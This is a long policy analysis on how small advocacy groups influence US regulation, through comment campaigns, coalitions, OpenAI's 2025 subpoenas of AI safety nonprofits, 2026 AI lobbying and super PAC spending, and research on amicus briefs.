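In a mass comment campaign, an advocacy group gets many people to send identical or nearly identical comments. In *Public Pressure*, Judge-Lord used text matching to link millions of comments from 2005 to 2020 to the groups that organised them. Just 100 organisations mobilised more than 80% of the comments. Most were public interest groups that lobbied in the same coalitions. Companies rarely ran campaigns to fake public support, and when they did, they were nearly always reacting to a large public interest campaign.

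Mass campaigns are thus a tool for critics of industry, but mainly for large organizations. A nonprofit with five employees is unlikely to have the mailing list or software to run a campaign, and would normally have to join another group's.

Form letters themselves seem to achieve little. Steven Balla and co-authors studied 1,049 comment campaigns aimed at 22 EPA rules, as summarised in Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*. The EPA was more likely to refer to groups' longer, more technical comments than to form letters. Changes to how many businesses a rule covered, or when it took effect, also matched the requests in technical comments more closely than those in form letters. Balla and co-authors attribute this to the law, since form letters contain little that an agency may lawfully use as a reason for its decision. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research with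 a similar finding, that individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information, while organised interests send enormous comments that appear designed for later lawsuits.

Agencies say much the same. After receiving comments from several campaigns on one rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau replied that a rough count of supporters and opponents might indicate public interest in a topic, but that it had to decide based on the facts and the law.

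Judge-Lord objects to comparing form letters with technical comments, because the same organisation often sends both. The Sierra Club, a large environmental group, has lawyers who write detailed comments and a digital team that collects signatures. These are meant to give the lawyers more influence, so a fair test would measure whether the signatures helped the whole coalition. He therefore grouped organisations into coalitions and checked, for a random sample of rules, whether each coalition got the outcome it wanted. He still found little evidence that pressure campaigns directly made coalitions more successful.

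However, if groups run public campaigns mainly when they expect to lose, those campaigns will look useless even if they help.

Campaigns may work better through Congress, since coalitions tend to do better when legislators support them, as the previous section noted. Judge-Lord found that members of Congress were more likely to get involved in a rule when groups had mobilised the public. In his *Conclusion*, he calls this the most likely way for campaigns to have an effect, but accepts that a controversial rule might attract both letters and legislators on its own. However, the legislators who took part sided disproportionately with coalitions led by business, so drawing Congress into a dispute can bring public interest groups more opponents than allies.

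*Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) examines comments from members of Congress on rules proposed by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, between 2010 and 2022. The commission was no more responsive to committee chairs or members of the majority party than to others, but it responded more to higher-quality comments. The study measures responsiveness by citations in the final rule, which can overstate influence. Still, it suggests that a small group with expertise but no mailing list could contribute by offering its analysis to a legislator who already plans to write to the agency.

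### When there is no comment period

All of this assumes that the agency asks for comments. Minovi and Choiniere (2025) found in *Access Denied* that six federal science agencies bypassed public comment on 182 of the roughly 600 final rules they issued in the first six months of the second Trump administration. Their employer, the Union of Concerned Scientists, is an advocacy group that opposes much of the administration's policy. Agencies can lawfully skip public comment for some rules, so the figure does not show how many of the 182 broke the law.

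Hart-Curran and Kranz describe ways agencies limit public comment. An "interim final rule" takes effect at once, and the agency invites comments afterwards. The agency is then supposed to answer them and issue a replacement, but one study found that agencies had never done so for about 60% of the interim rules published since the early 1990s. Agencies have also stretched the exemptions in the Administrative Procedure Act. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services dropped a 1971 policy of inviting comments on rules about matters such as grants and contracts even where the Act did not require it.

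Courts can strike down some rules issued without prior public comment. In February 2026 the Justice Department changed the appeals process in deportation cases through an interim final rule, claiming that exemptions for internal procedure and foreign affairs let it skip prior comment. A federal district court rejected both claims and struck down the parts of the rule that needed prior comment. The government has appealed. But a ruling may come too late, because a rule that takes effect immediately can change what companies do long before a judge reviews it.

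Small groups have more power over a "direct final rule" than over a rule made through the normal procedure. An agency can use this shortcut when it expects no objections. If anyone sends an adverse comment before the rule takes effect, the agency is supposed to withdraw the rule and start again with an ordinary proposal. A single short letter can therefore force a full comment period if someone notices the rule in time.

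### What happens in AI dockets

Tran and colleagues measured the evidence people supplied in the AI comments described in the first section. They could not test whether the comments influenced regulators because many of the 40 dockets have not led to regulation. Civil society comments cited more sources, but that does not show that a regulator read the comments, believed them or changed anything in response.

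Civil society groups cited more of every kind of source than businesses did, including more than three times as many research articles and about twice as many legal sources. Businesses relied mostly on websites. But trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual companies, and the gap between the associations and civil society groups could be due to chance. Companies may be leaving the documentation to their associations. A regulator who reads both will find industry's side better supported than the figure for businesses alone suggests.

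A long list of references can still be weak. Thirty-eight commenters accounted for 55% of all citations to an organisation's own work, and 13 of those commenters were civil society groups. An official might reasonably give less weight to a nonprofit that mainly cites its own reports. About 42% of the research articles cited were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed when the comment was sent. Because the field moves so fast, a group that finds and explains recent work may tell an agency something new, but it should also explain how far the agency can rely on that work.

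*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three national consultations on AI, looking at who took part, how officials had invited them and whether the government showed that it had used the replies.

| Consultation | Submissions | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024, on AI models that anyone can download | 326 | 74% individuals; 30 firms and 17 nonprofits |
| Australia, 2023, on responsible AI | 510, of which 447 were public | 36% of the public submissions from individuals, about 14% from nonprofits |
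| Colombia, 2024, on a plan for ethical AI | 73 | 42 from academia, 3 from civil society organisations |

None of the governments advertised its consultation widely. Australia did the most to hear from people in other ways, holding round tables and an online meeting that 345 people attended. Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials in any of the three countries had responded to what they heard, and concluded that policymakers are not really listening.

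That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Officials can take an idea from a submission without saying so, especially when no law requires them to explain themselves. The American consultation was a request for comment without a draft rule, so the duty to answer did not apply. The study does show that participants could not find out whether they had made a difference, which makes it hard for a small group to use one consultation to improve its approach to the next.

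The low numbers make a small group's submission less likely to be lost among similar ones. In the American docket, a careful submission from a small nonprofit would have been one of only 17 from the whole sector, and it might have been the only one to address a neglected technical question. Officials could still have ignored it.

### A weak and a strong comment on the same rule

Imagine that Congress orders an agency to collect reports of AI incidents that "endanger public safety". The agency proposes requiring developers of the largest models to report, within 30 days, any incident that causes a death or more than $10 million in damage. It explains that a broader rule would bring in 5,000 reports a year, more than its staff could read.

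One nonprofit writes that AI is advancing dangerously fast, that 30 days is far too long, and that 20,000 of its supporters want a stronger rule. The agency can answer this comment and dozens like it in one sentence, because the nonprofit has not disputed the agency's reasoning or said what a stronger rule would require.

A second nonprofit sends four pages and a supporting spreadsheet. It puts its requests in the opening paragraph so that a junior official will not miss them. Its two researchers reviewed 60 publicly documented incidents and found that only four would meet the proposed threshold. In 11 of the others, a model gained access to an outside computer system without permission but caused no serious damage. Using incident logs published by two developers, the researchers estimate that a rule covering such cases would produce about 300 reports a year instead of 5,000.

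The commenters also raise a legal problem. Congress asked for reports of incidents that endanger the public, but the proposal covers only incidents that have already caused serious harm. They offer a sentence the agency could paste into the rule: "A developer shall report any unauthorised access by a model to an outside system within 72 hours of discovering it." A full report could follow within the original 30 days.

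The agency now has to defend its figure of 5,000 and explain why the law lets it leave out near misses. It may have good answers, for example that the two developers' logs are unrepresentative or that 72 hours is too short to establish what happened. It could also accept the new category of incident but allow a week for the first report.

If the final rule contains the 72-hour deadline and the group's wording, the docket will show whether anyone else asked for them. If the agency ignores the comment, a court might send the rule back, but only if someone with standing sues on the grounds that the rule is too weak.

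## How far greater resources decide the outcome

The nonprofit in that example had two researchers free to read 60 incident reports. Many small groups have no staff to spare for such work, while any large company the rule covered could have hired a law firm, commissioned an economist and met the agency's staff before the proposal came out. This resource asymmetry between industry and its critics covers money, staff, technical information, private access to officials, and the ability to wait out delays and pay for lawyers. If a resource only gets companies into more proceedings, a small group can respond by concentrating on one, but careful targeting will not be enough if the resource also helps companies win that proceeding.

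### Money, staff and who turns up

Wagner and colleagues counted who took part in making 90 rules on toxic air pollution that the EPA issued between 1994 and 2009. Industry commented on every rule, and public interest groups commented on 48% of them. The average rule drew 35 comments from industry and 2.4 from public interest groups.

The main reason is probably the staff time each comment takes. Someone has to read a long technical proposal, reconstruct the agency's reasoning and write a detailed reply, so even an expert environmental group has to choose a few rules and skip the rest. Financial regulation shows a similar pattern. A team led by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter studied more than 260,000 comments on rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Wealthier organisations commented more often than poorer ones, even among organisations of the same type, according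 to The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*.

Commenting in large numbers also seems to increase influence. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, and their influence grew as their share of the comments rose.

The air pollution study supports the same conclusion. Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made changes on 13 of them. Of all the changes, 83% weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. Rules with more industry comments had more weakening changes (a correlation of 0.56).

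These figures call for some caution because the EPA seldom said who had asked for a change, and Wagner and colleagues assumed that industry had requested every weakening one. The students who classified the changes also often disagreed with each other. Their agreement score for changes that favoured the public interest was as low as 0.36, below the researchers' target of at least 0.75. Stricter proposals might also attract more industry comments and contain more provisions to weaken, which would produce the same correlation.

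Industry had the advantage of numbers, and its individual requests also succeeded more often. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. Public interest groups may simply have asked for more. The law may also favour deletions, because a substantial new requirement is more likely than a deletion to need a supplemental proposal. This would put an AI safety group that wants to add a reporting duty at a disadvantage to a company that wants to delete one.

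### Technical information

Carpenter and his co-authors think money works largely by paying for expertise. Companies worth more than $10 billion sent comments with around 1,000 technical terms in them, compared with about 100 for smaller companies. For each legal citation in a comment, about 14 more of its words appeared in the final rule. This is a correlation, so adding citations may not have the same effect. The finding is still fairly encouraging for small groups, since one good lawyer costs much less than a lobbying department. The researchers suggest that legal help or subsidies for poorer commenters might narrow the gap.

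A lawyer can't supply facts that only the company has. Wagner and colleagues quote interviews from earlier research by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in which an EPA official said the agency consulted industry so early because staff would otherwise be writing ridiculous rules from textbooks about plants they didn't understand. A corporate official described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, with technical data, and giving it to the agency before the agency's own process had really begun. "It had a tremendous impact," the official said. Companies may overstate their influence, but busy staff have an obvious reason to start from a finished draft. AI developers have a similar advantage, because they know how their models behave in internal tests, while outsiders mostly know what the developers publish.

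Expertise without other resources may bring more recognition than influence. *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker, describes their study of rulemaking at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They used a language model to read more than 65,000 comment letters on 417 rules that the SEC proposed between 1995 and 2024, and matched about 395,000 answers to the SEC's questions. The SEC cited academics, auditors and lawyers far more often than their success in getting the rules they wanted would predict. It seems to have used their letters to explain its decisions even when it had not taken their advice.

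### Private access

Before the EPA published its air pollution proposals, industry had far more contact with the agency than any other group did. Wagner and colleagues found an average of 84 informal industry contacts per rule, such as meetings, calls and letters, plus 86 written exchanges that began with formal requests for information. State regulators averaged nine contacts and public interest groups 0.7. The EPA did not have to log these contacts, so the true totals may be higher, but former staff told the researchers that the logs were not biased towards any side.

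The SEC study gives some idea of how much early access might help. Companies agreed with the text of the SEC's proposals 64% of the time, and retail investors (ordinary people who own shares) agreed 39% of the time. When answering the same question, companies were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average letter writer to agree with the proposal. The proposal was about 7.2 points more likely to reflect the views of companies that had met SEC officials. The gain was even larger for retail investors who had a meeting, but only about 1% of retail responses came with one, compared with 15% of company responses.

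Companies had lost much of their advantage by the end of the process. Among the provisions that the SEC adopted, it had shrunk to about 1.2 points. Among those it dropped, retail investors were about 7 points more likely than average to get the outcome they wanted, and companies were 8.8 points less likely. Downing and colleagues think that an agency facing strong objections often finds it easier to abandon a provision than to rewrite it. They measured agreement rather than influence, and the SEC may have agreed with companies for good reasons. Still, the pattern suggests that people with few resources can help stop something more easily than they can help design it.

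A second study of the SEC, *Comments that Count*, looked at rules on how companies are governed. The SEC was more likely to cite letters from publicly traded companies than other letters, and more likely to make material changes in line with them, especially when the letters favoured managers. When the final rules came out, share prices fell at the companies whose letters the SEC had cited for such changes. Corporate lobbying may therefore have helped executives at the expense of the shareholders who were paying for it.

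Outsiders get another chance to lobby privately when the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews a draft rule. Haeder and Yackee (2015) used plagiarism-detection software to compare drafts of final rules before and after this review. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's summary, *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, rules changed more when more groups lobbied OIRA, and more still when the lobbying was done by experienced firms. A rule was also more likely to change when business lobbied unopposed, but not when public interest groups did.

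The Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, reads this as proof that OIRA leans towards industry. But businesses may instead be choosing to lobby on rules that OIRA was going to change anyway. If the finding is right, a small group might do some good at OIRA just by offering an account other than industry's. In the centre's own earlier count of people at OIRA meetings, 65% represented regulated industries and 12% represented public interest groups.

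Hiring former officials looks like another way to buy access, and industry does most of it. In Dwidar and Thomas's sample of 50 interest groups, 56% of the lobbyists had worked for the federal government, and business, trade and professional organisations employed 84% of those former officials. Yet groups with more former officials got no more of their wording into final rules, even when the lobbyists had worked at federal agencies. Dwidar and Thomas suggest that former officials may be most useful before a proposal appears, when they hear early that an agency is planning something, a benefit that comparing comments with final rules would not detect.

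### Delay and legal cost

The EPA revised about 70% of the air pollution rules at least once after finishing them, mostly without a new comment period. Opponents filed petitions or lawsuits over 20 of the 90 rules. Industry alone challenged nine of these, public interest groups alone challenged four, and both challenged seven. This gap was much smaller than the gap in early contacts. Public interest groups seem to have saved some of their limited effort for the courts.

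Companies, unlike nonprofits, can save money by delaying a regulation. Wagner and colleagues quote a calculation about federal workplace safety standards, which court challenges delayed by an average of two years. At 8% interest, postponing the cost of compliance could save an industry $320,000. Its trade association could pay lawyers up to $640 an hour and still come out ahead, even if it lost the case.

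A group can also lose what it won in a rulemaking if it does not take part in the litigation that follows. Coglianese studied an EPA rule on wood-preserving chemicals that drew comments from 267 individuals and groups. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund, two large environmental organisations, were very active and got some of what they wanted. But neither was among the only three groups that went on to the litigation, which undercut positions the two organisations had won. If organisations of that size could not or did not stay involved to the end, a group with three staff would struggle to, and would need an ally who could take over in court.

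### Why money does not simply win

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that about 60% of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. One reason is that rich and poor organisations often end up on the same side of an issue, so the two sides' resources are more even than those of individual groups. Another is that any policy is hard to change, because supporters have to get the change onto a crowded agenda and opponents can stop it at any one stage.

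A bias towards the status quo favours whoever is content with existing policy. This currently puts AI safety advocates at a disadvantage, because Congress has not regulated AI and companies that want light federal regulation get their way whenever it does not act. The same bias would help safety groups defend a law once it existed.

Dwidar and Thomas also found no significant link between a group's income and its influence on rules, although annual revenue in their sample ranged from under $8,000 to $284 million. Carpenter's team found that agencies borrowed more text from wealthier organisations. The two results may be compatible because Dwidar and Thomas adjusted for the length of comments, and longer comments had more influence. If money pays for long, detailed comments, that adjustment would hide much of its effect on influence. Their sample also included only organisations that had filed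 at least one lobbying report, which leaves out the smallest.

Small groups can draw on their allies' resources. Dwidar (2022) found that federal agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions with varied members over those from coalitions dominated by business. Varied members may bring different information, and officials may trust a request more when it comes from groups that seldom agree. Companies also benefit from joining together. In the SEC study, companies that commented through an association were about 5 points more likely to agree with proposals and 2.5 points more likely to agree with adopted rules.

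Public attention may matter more than resources. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business has the most political influence when voters are paying little attention. On an obscure technical subject, politicians have little to gain from learning the details and tend to defer to companies that know them. As the public and politicians pay more attention to an issue, politicians start to worry about votes, and expertise and quiet lobbying count for less. His main cases were rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan.

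The evidence from rulemaking loosely fits the argument that public attention weakens business's advantage. Most of the air pollution rules drew little public attention, and industry dominated them. Dwidar and Thomas found that a comment had less influence when a proposal attracted more comments, though the result was statistically significant in only one of their two main models. This suggests that everyone has less influence in a crowded docket, not that business loses its advantage. The Federal Reserve's cap on debit card fees is a counterexample to any simple version of the argument, because the banks got the cap raised by three-quarters despite intense public and congressional attention.

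### The gap between AI companies and their critics

AI companies have been quickly increasing their spending on lobbying. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its own, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Google and Microsoft spent more than either, but about as much as they had in previous years. In the third quarter, Meta spent the most on lobbying of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

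| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Google | January to June | about $6.5 million |
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million |
| Microsoft | January to June | about $5 million |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million |

The larger companies' totals cover many subjects besides AI, and none of the figures include state lobbying. Trade associations add to this spending. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in lobbying spending by 11 technology companies and their associations between January and March.

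Encode, an AI policy group that helped to draft SB 53, had three full-time staff in October 2025. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies and campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, had one, its founder Tyler Johnston. If each of these four people cost $200,000 a year, including rent and other overheads, Anthropic's lobbying budget for six months would pay for both organisations for more than four years.

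Companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, has substantial backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

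These groups copied the cryptocurrency industry's method of rewarding friendly candidates and spending large sums against a few hostile ones, to show other politicians the consequences of supporting or opposing the industry. Win rates overstate how well this method works. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Backing favourites could raise Fairshake's win rate without changing any results, just as picking winnable campaigns could for a nonprofit.

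Most of the Republicans that either AI network backed in close races in November lost. In competitive general elections, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

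None of this proves that the money had no effect. It was a good year for Democrats, and some candidates might have lost by more without help. The networks had also put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races as of a few days before the vote, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Sledge attributes this caution to public hostility to data centres and AI's effect on jobs. That would fit Culpepper's argument, since a well-funded industry seems to have decided that spending openly could do more harm than good.

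In a Democratic primary in New York in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a defeat for the policy. Bores later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

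The elections probably weakened the threat that AI money poses to members of Congress, though Leading the Future still had just over $20 million. They are much weaker evidence about agencies. Few voters will ever hear about the wording of a reporting threshold or a technical standard, and on such questions companies keep their advantages in staff, information and access.

### Are AI safety advocates really poor?

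Some critics of AI safety groups argue that AI safety advocacy is itself a well-financed lobby, because a few very rich donors and a major AI company pay for it. They reject the description of these groups as small nonprofits facing giant companies.

Some supporters of AI regulation also have substantial funding. In the Bores race, the side that wanted more regulation outspent its opponents by nearly two to one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that it does not use the money for elections. In Colorado, a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen spent $977,000 to help a Democrat, Manny Rutinel, win his primary. Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, whom Rutinel beat in November. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute, one of the best-known AI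 safety nonprofits, received a gift of cryptocurrency then worth several hundred million dollars.

Andreessen and Horowitz together gave Leading the Future $50 million, more than three times what Public First spent on Bores. Small groups also cannot draw on most of the money on their own side, because a donation to a super PAC does not pay anyone at Encode to read a draft rule. Anthropic's interests overlap only partly with those of safety groups, and it is one of the defendants in Public Citizen's lawsuit against the development of new models.

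The critics are largely right about elections and a few large institutions, but wrong about groups such as Encode and the Midas Project. Most of these figures concern campaign spending, which is a poor guide to what donors give to groups that write comments and complaints.

A group that depends on a few donors is vulnerable if one of them loses interest, and opponents can question who is behind it. In 2025 OpenAI used a legal demand to ask its critics about their funding. Industry's own funding can also be hard to trace. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

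### OpenAI's subpoenas

A subpoena is a formal demand for evidence that a judge can enforce. In a US lawsuit, each side can send subpoenas to outsiders who may hold relevant documents. OpenAI was defending itself against a suit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who opposed its restructuring.

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI served two subpoenas on Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, in early August 2025. One was addressed to Encode and the other to Calvin personally. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy came to the door as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. On August 19, Johnston got a message from his roommate that a man was knocking with legal papers, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

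NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) found that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Besides Encode and the Midas Project, The Verge names the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group Ekō and the San Francisco Foundation, so not all of the groups were small. Six of the seven had no part in Musk's lawsuit, according to Particle News' *OpenAI’s Subpoenas Draw Backlash From Nonprofits in Musk Lawsuit*. The seventh, Encode, had filed an amicus brief supporting some of his arguments.

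OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the demands, and *OpenAI #15*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces them. Several concerned Musk, including whether he had helped to found Encode or given it money. OpenAI also asked Encode to identify all its funders, with amounts and dates, and to hand over every document about OpenAI's governance or any change to it. It also wanted all documents and communications about SB 53, which would have included Calvin's messages to California legislators about a bill still before them. The demands to Johnston did not mention the bill but also covered funding and OpenAI's governance. He said answering them would have meant listing practically every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring.

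Kwon called the subpoenas a routine step. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with Musk, a competitor, because Encode had quickly sided with him and had not fully disclosed its funding. He raised the same suspicion about newer groups, such as the Midas Project, that had campaigned against the restructuring. According to Kwon, lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower request. He added that deputies often serve legal papers part-time and that this one had phoned ahead.

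This explains part of what OpenAI did. A company may fairly ask whether its opponent in court paid for a brief against it, and Mowshowitz, who is scathing about the episode, thought the question about Musk's donations was reasonable. It is much harder to see why a dispute with Musk required every document about SB 53. OpenAI also had its own records of its governance. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, defended the company's right to take part in debates about regulation but said publicly that "this doesn't seem great", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

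Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode and that nobody there had ever spoken to him. Johnston said that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk was paying him, he would have replied, "man I wish".

The courts seem to have played little part in the outcome. Encode's lawyers said some of the documents did not exist and refused to hand over others. According to Calvin, OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon said only that discovery, the evidence-gathering stage of the case, had closed. Neither described a judge ordering Encode to comply. Calvin also said a magistrate judge had chastised OpenAI for its broader conduct during discovery in the Musk case, but by his account this was not a ruling on Encode's subpoena. A jury eventually threw out Musk's suit, according to a headline carried with PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*.

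A subpoena can do damage without a ruling. Particle News, an aggregator, says the groups reported insurance denials and legal slowdowns. The link to the subpoenas rests on the groups' own account, but an insurer could easily see a nonprofit in a legal dispute with OpenAI as a bad risk. Without liability cover, a small organisation may hesitate to publish anything that could get it sued. The subpoenas also took up the time of Encode's general counsel, when the organisation had three full-time staff. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life.

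If OpenAI meant to silence Encode and the Midas Project, which it denies, it failed. Encode kept working on SB 53, and Calvin waited until the governor had signed it to describe the subpoenas publicly, to avoid distracting from the bill. His account brought OpenAI weeks of bad publicity while two attorneys general were deciding on its restructuring. The effect on other groups is harder to judge, because a group that backed away would have had little reason to announce it. Johnston said he might have given in if he had been a little less experienced.

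## When amicus briefs sway a court

OpenAI's lawyers noticed Encode because it had filed an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit. For a small group, such a brief is the cheapest way to take part in a court case. The group needs no right to sue and no budget for a trial. But the group that files the brief, called an amicus, has little power in the case. It can't demand documents, call witnesses, settle or appeal.

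### How a brief reaches the judge

In a federal trial court, the judge decides whether to accept an amicus brief. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) is a typical request. Encode's lawyers first asked all the parties for consent. Musk's side agreed, but OpenAI, Microsoft and two individual defendants refused. The lawyers then sent the judge the finished brief with a short motion explaining why she should read it. They pointed to Encode's work on AI legislation and to earlier rulings in which federal judges in California had admitted briefs with "great liberality". They also declared that no party's lawyer had written any of the brief and that only Encode and its lawyers had paid for it. Without such a declaration, a litigant could use a friendly nonprofit to submit extra pages of its own argument.

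Other judges are stricter. In 1997 Richard Posner, chief judge of a federal appeals court, refused an amicus brief and complained that the vast majority he had read in 16 years had not helped him. Most, he said, came from allies of one side and repeated that side's arguments. The Supreme Court, by contrast, has admitted amicus briefs freely since the late 1950s.

A useful brief adds something the parties left out, such as a legal argument, a technical explanation or an account of how a ruling would affect other people. It usually can't add a new issue, because the Supreme Court generally won't decide a point that only an amicus has raised. *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961) is one famous exception. The Court overruled its own 1949 decision and barred state prosecutors from using illegally seized evidence, although only an amicus, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), had asked it to overrule that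 decision.

Trial courts are also wary of new facts in amicus briefs. If the parties dispute what happened, the judge or jury needs evidence from witnesses whom the other side can question, which a brief does not provide.

### New information or a show of support

In *Friends of the Court*, Collins (2004) tested political scientists' two main explanations of how amicus briefs might work against each other. According to the information hypothesis, a brief helps by giving judges arguments and facts that strengthen one side's case. According to the affected groups hypothesis, it helps by showing judges how many people and organisations the decision will affect.

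A small group's best strategy depends on which hypothesis is right. If judges respond to the number of people affected, a coalition should collect as many signatures as it can, but if they respond to information, more signatures add nothing and the money should go to a lawyer who can find an argument the parties missed. Researchers typically test the first hypothesis by counting signatories and the second by counting briefs. Collins found that amicus support in the Supreme Court increased a side's chance of winning, and that the information hypothesis explained the increase better. However, the number of briefs is a crude measure of information, because ten briefs may contain only one new argument if Posner was right about repetition.

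Briefs might also make no difference, because judges vote according to political views they already hold.

### Fifty years of Supreme Court cases

*The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court* (Kearney and Merrill, 2000), the largest early study, records the result of every case argued before the Court in its 1946 to 1995 terms and counts the amicus briefs on each side. The number of briefs rose by more than 800% over that period, and by the end 85% of argued cases had at least one.

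A side with one or two briefs did somewhat better than an opponent with none, but a larger lead brought no further advantage. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that justices try to please whichever side has more organised support. Briefs from experienced lawyers seemed to succeed more often. Among frequent filers, the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, had the best record. The ACLU and the main American trade union federation had some success, but less than the Solicitor General.

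Briefs also helped respondents, who are defending a lower court's ruling, more than petitioners, who are trying to overturn it. Kearney and Merrill suggest that respondents more often have inexperienced lawyers, so an amicus has more to add. They cautiously read their results as support for the view that briefs work by supplying useful information. If they are right about the lawyers, a small group should look for a case where the side it favours has a weak legal team.

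Simply counting briefs gives one from an unknown nonprofit the same weight as one from a famous organisation. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Hitt (2013), in *Quality Over Quantity*, tried to correct this with data from 1946 to 2001. They mapped which groups had signed briefs together and scored each group by its eigenvector centrality. A group scores highly if it has many co-signers who also score highly, so one brief signed with a well-connected organisation can raise a group's score more than several signed with obscure ones.

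The side with the more powerful groups had an advantage when both sides had about the same number of briefs, but the signatories' power mattered little when one side had far more. For liberal groups, the size of the effect also depended on the justice's ideology.

*Knox v. SEIU*, a 2012 case about union fees, illustrates their argument. Two amicus briefs supported the union and one supported the workers suing it. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a well-connected conservative legal group, filed the workers' brief with two allies. They asked the Court to go beyond its precedent, which the workers had not requested, and five justices did so.

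A group with a handful of staff will probably never be central to the network, and former law clerks report that not every justice reads every brief. But clerks at least skim most of them, and a small group can supply the analysis for a brief that a better-known organisation signs.

### Why briefs and wins may go together anyway

None of these studies assigned briefs to cases at random, so the side with amicus support might have won without it. Groups pick promising cases, as they pick winnable campaigns, and in court they have an extra reason to avoid hopeless ones because a loss can set a harmful precedent. A strong legal argument will attract both amici and judges, so the briefs will look effective even if nobody reads them. A litigant with a good legal team may also be better at both recruiting supporters and arguing the case.

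Researchers can adjust for part of this. Another study by Collins, published in 2007, is among those that account for judges' ideology when estimating the effect of briefs. But nobody has a comparable measure of how strong a case was before the amici filed.

A citation does not prove that a brief swayed the court. Kearney and Merrill found that briefs the justices cited were no more likely to be on the winning side than those they did not cite. Judges, like agencies, may cite an outsider's argument to reject it.

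Better evidence comes from rulings that adopt something only an amicus had proposed, as in *Mapp* and *Knox*. Both easily pass the specificity test set out earlier. Even so, the justices may have already wanted to change the law and welcomed a brief that gave them the chance. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues accept that ideology must have played a part in *Knox*.

### Lower courts

Very few lawsuits reach the Supreme Court. In *Judges and Friends*, Collins and Martinek (2011) studied the federal courts of appeals, which receive more amicus briefs in total than the Supreme Court does. They examined how each judge voted in a random sample of 30 published decisions a year from each of 12 courts between 1997 and 2002.

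Liberal briefs made conservative and moderately conservative judges more likely to vote for the liberal side, which in economic cases usually meant an employee rather than an employer. Conservative briefs made moderate and conservative judges more likely to vote for the conservative side. Neither theory Collins and Martinek tested predicts this pattern. If judges accepted only arguments they already liked, conservatives would have ignored the liberal briefs. If they followed the side with more briefs, liberal judges would have responded too.

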